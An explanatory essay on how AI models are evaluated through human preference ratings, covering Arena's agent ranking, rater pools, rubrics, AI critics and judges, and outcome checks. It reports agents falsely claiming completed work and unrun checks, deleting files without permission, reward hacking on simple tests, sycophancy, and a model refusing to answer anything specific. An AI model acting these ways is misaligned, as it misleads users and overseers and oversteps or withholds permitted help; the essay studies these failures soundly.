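The ranking began with five signals: whether the user clicked "approve" or "disapprove" at the end of a task, whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints, how well the model responded to corrections, how quickly it recovered from its own failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist, which Arena calls tool hallucination.

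In November, Arena renamed the approval signal "Task Completion" and stopped counting tool hallucination towards the score. Three of the four remaining signals depend on the user's reaction, and only the fourth, which tracks failed commands, measures something that happened on the computer. The ranking depends less on users' taste than it used to, but it still depends largely on their approval, so an agent that persuades its user that the work is finished gets credit for completing it.

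Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In October it launched a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, which counts false claims of completion, actions beyond what the user allowed and statements wrongly attributed to the user. Even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. These failures don't directly lower a model's place in the main agent ranking.

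The choice of signals also changes which model ranks higher. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall ranking by 107 points, but on task completion alone, the company's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 8 points ahead of Fable 5.2.

### New raters and experts

Arena's changes are part of a wider search for evidence that doesn't come from the raters who shaped the model. The simplest step is to test with people who provided no training data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the left-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. The small drop shows that the reward models had mostly learned preferences common to the whole pool rather than individual quirks.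 However, new raters of the same kind would also share most of the pool's mistakes.

Raters with different training can expose more flaws, as the better-supervised raters of 2020 did with copied summaries of Reddit posts. But a separate pool of raters is not necessarily independent. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) criticises Arena because models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular there, but it also criticises the private leaderboards that some companies run with hidden prompts and their own experts. If such a company also sells ratings for training, its experts may favour the models that learned from its data, and outsiders can't inspect the test to check for this bias.

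Experts with more time find errors that ordinary raters miss, as Hosking and colleagues did in authoritative-sounding responses. Such checking is too slow for a developer to do for every rating, but a random sample of 300 responses is enough to estimate an error rate of 25% to within about 5 points, which would reveal a gap as large as the one Hosking and colleagues found. Expertise helps less where experts don't share a standard, as with the psychiatrists who barely agreed about chatbot responses.

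### Rubrics and AI critics

With a rubric, raters look for particular faults instead of giving an overall impression. A rubric can also cover faults that would rarely come up in ordinary use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a test of 37 kinds of behaviour, in which models face several turns of pressure and receive graded scores instead of a pass or fail. A test like this can check for sycophancy even if users wouldn't complain about it.

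A rubric doesn't measure anything its writers left out. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in 2025 but no release test for it, so the rule had no effect on the decision to release the model. A rubric also stops being an independent check once developers train on it, as the medical run in *Rubric Dropout* showed.

Raters may also miss a fault even when they know what to look for. An AI critic is a model that helps by pointing out possible errors in a response, leaving the verdict to a person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to review computer code. People preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

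Critic models also invent errors, which can mislead a rater who would otherwise have been right. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which is the main argument for keeping a person in the process. But the person must be able to confirm an error once the critic has pointed it out, which is easy when a line of code crashes and much harder when a long argument contains an invented statistic.

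### AI judges

An AI judge rates responses in place of a person, which makes it cheap enough to use on every response. Developers usually justify this by comparing its choices with people's. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another.

An average like this can hide where the judge fails. Suppose raters nearly all agree on 70% of pairs, and the judge matches a rater 95% of the time on those pairs. On the other 30%, raters split evenly, so any judge will match a randomly chosen rater only half the time on average. Overall agreement is still 81.5%. The contested pairs are likely to include questions of tone and values, where a developer most needs to know what people think.

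Language models used as judges also favour their own responses. In September 2026, Arena reported that models preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. People miss errors too, so that comparison doesn't show whether the models or the people were wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined self-preference on tasks with checkable answers. Much of it was justified, because stronger models often did give the better answer. It was harmful when a judge's own answer was wrong, because the judge tended to prefer that answer anyway, which makes judges least trustworthy on problems they can't solve.

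A judge that agreed perfectly with human raters would still accept the same persuasive wrong answers, so a developer should also test it on responses with known faults. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes AutoEval scores as rankings by reward models built on millions of Arena users' preferences. Arena offers these scores immediately, while human votes accumulate. A policy trained on the same preferences might do well on AutoEval for the same reasons it did well in training.

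### Checking what happened

Some tasks can be scored without preference ratings, for example by checking whether a program runs or a sum is right. InstructGPT did worse than the original GPT-3 on reading comprehension tests scored this way, even though raters clearly preferred it.

Checks of this kind can also avoid the circularity when they provide the reward for training and people judge the result. In November 2026, Arena reported on computer-using agents that judge an application by operating it. Training a model with a reward that came only from this interaction raised its Arena score by 50 points, which corresponds to winning 57% of comparisons with the version before training. This is better evidence of improvement than the gain of the image generator trained on votes, because the reward depended on whether the software worked and was therefore at least partly independent of voters'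 approval.

However, the checks have to cover what matters. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs that pass two simple tests, but its programs often failed the full set. A check can also accurately measure the wrong thing. For example, an application can pass every functional test and still be so confusing that nobody uses it. Other tasks, such as giving advice about a quarrel with a friend, have no known answer to check against.

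The most important result of advice may come weeks later. The GPT-4o update is evidence that a longer evaluation can change how a model is judged, because people who tried it briefly seemed to like it, but its fault was obvious within days of the full release. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows from this, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its posts how it would measure that satisfaction.

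Long-term measures are slow and hard to interpret. Someone who feels better after a month of using a chatbot might have felt better anyway, so a developer needs to assign versions at random and keep the groups apart for the whole month. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Choosing what to measure is even harder. If a model encourages lonely people to rely on it, they may come back every day and report being satisfied, so a developer who measured usage and satisfaction would mistake the harm for success. It would be more informative to measure whether users kept up their friendships or followed through on their plans, but users would have to share more of their lives with the developer.

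### Where preference is the right test

For some qualities, people's reactions are very close to what a developer wants to measure. If readers don't find a joke funny or a letter of condolence comforting, no other test can show that it succeeded. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 human comparisons of how positive a story's continuation was, and another on the output of a classifier trained on product reviews. Raters preferred the first model's continuations 77% of the time. These raters came from the same pool as the people who had supplied the comparisons, but this circularity matters less here, because a text that strikes people as cheerful is cheerful in the sense the researchers meant.

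Usefulness to the person asking is another such quality. On Arena, unlike in the InstructGPT ratings, the person who votes also asked the question, so they know whether the answer met their need. Users also bring new questions every day, so developers can't rely on a fixed set of memorised answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this strength, and note that multiple-choice tests have failed to reflect the open-ended ways in which people use these models.

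Preference ratings can also expose the faults of other checks. A model that refused to say anything specific would never make a false claim. Arena's factuality score doesn't penalise such a model, because the score is meant to count confident misstatements. Arena relies on votes to lower the model's ranking, since people who ask a question rarely prefer a response that doesn't answer it.
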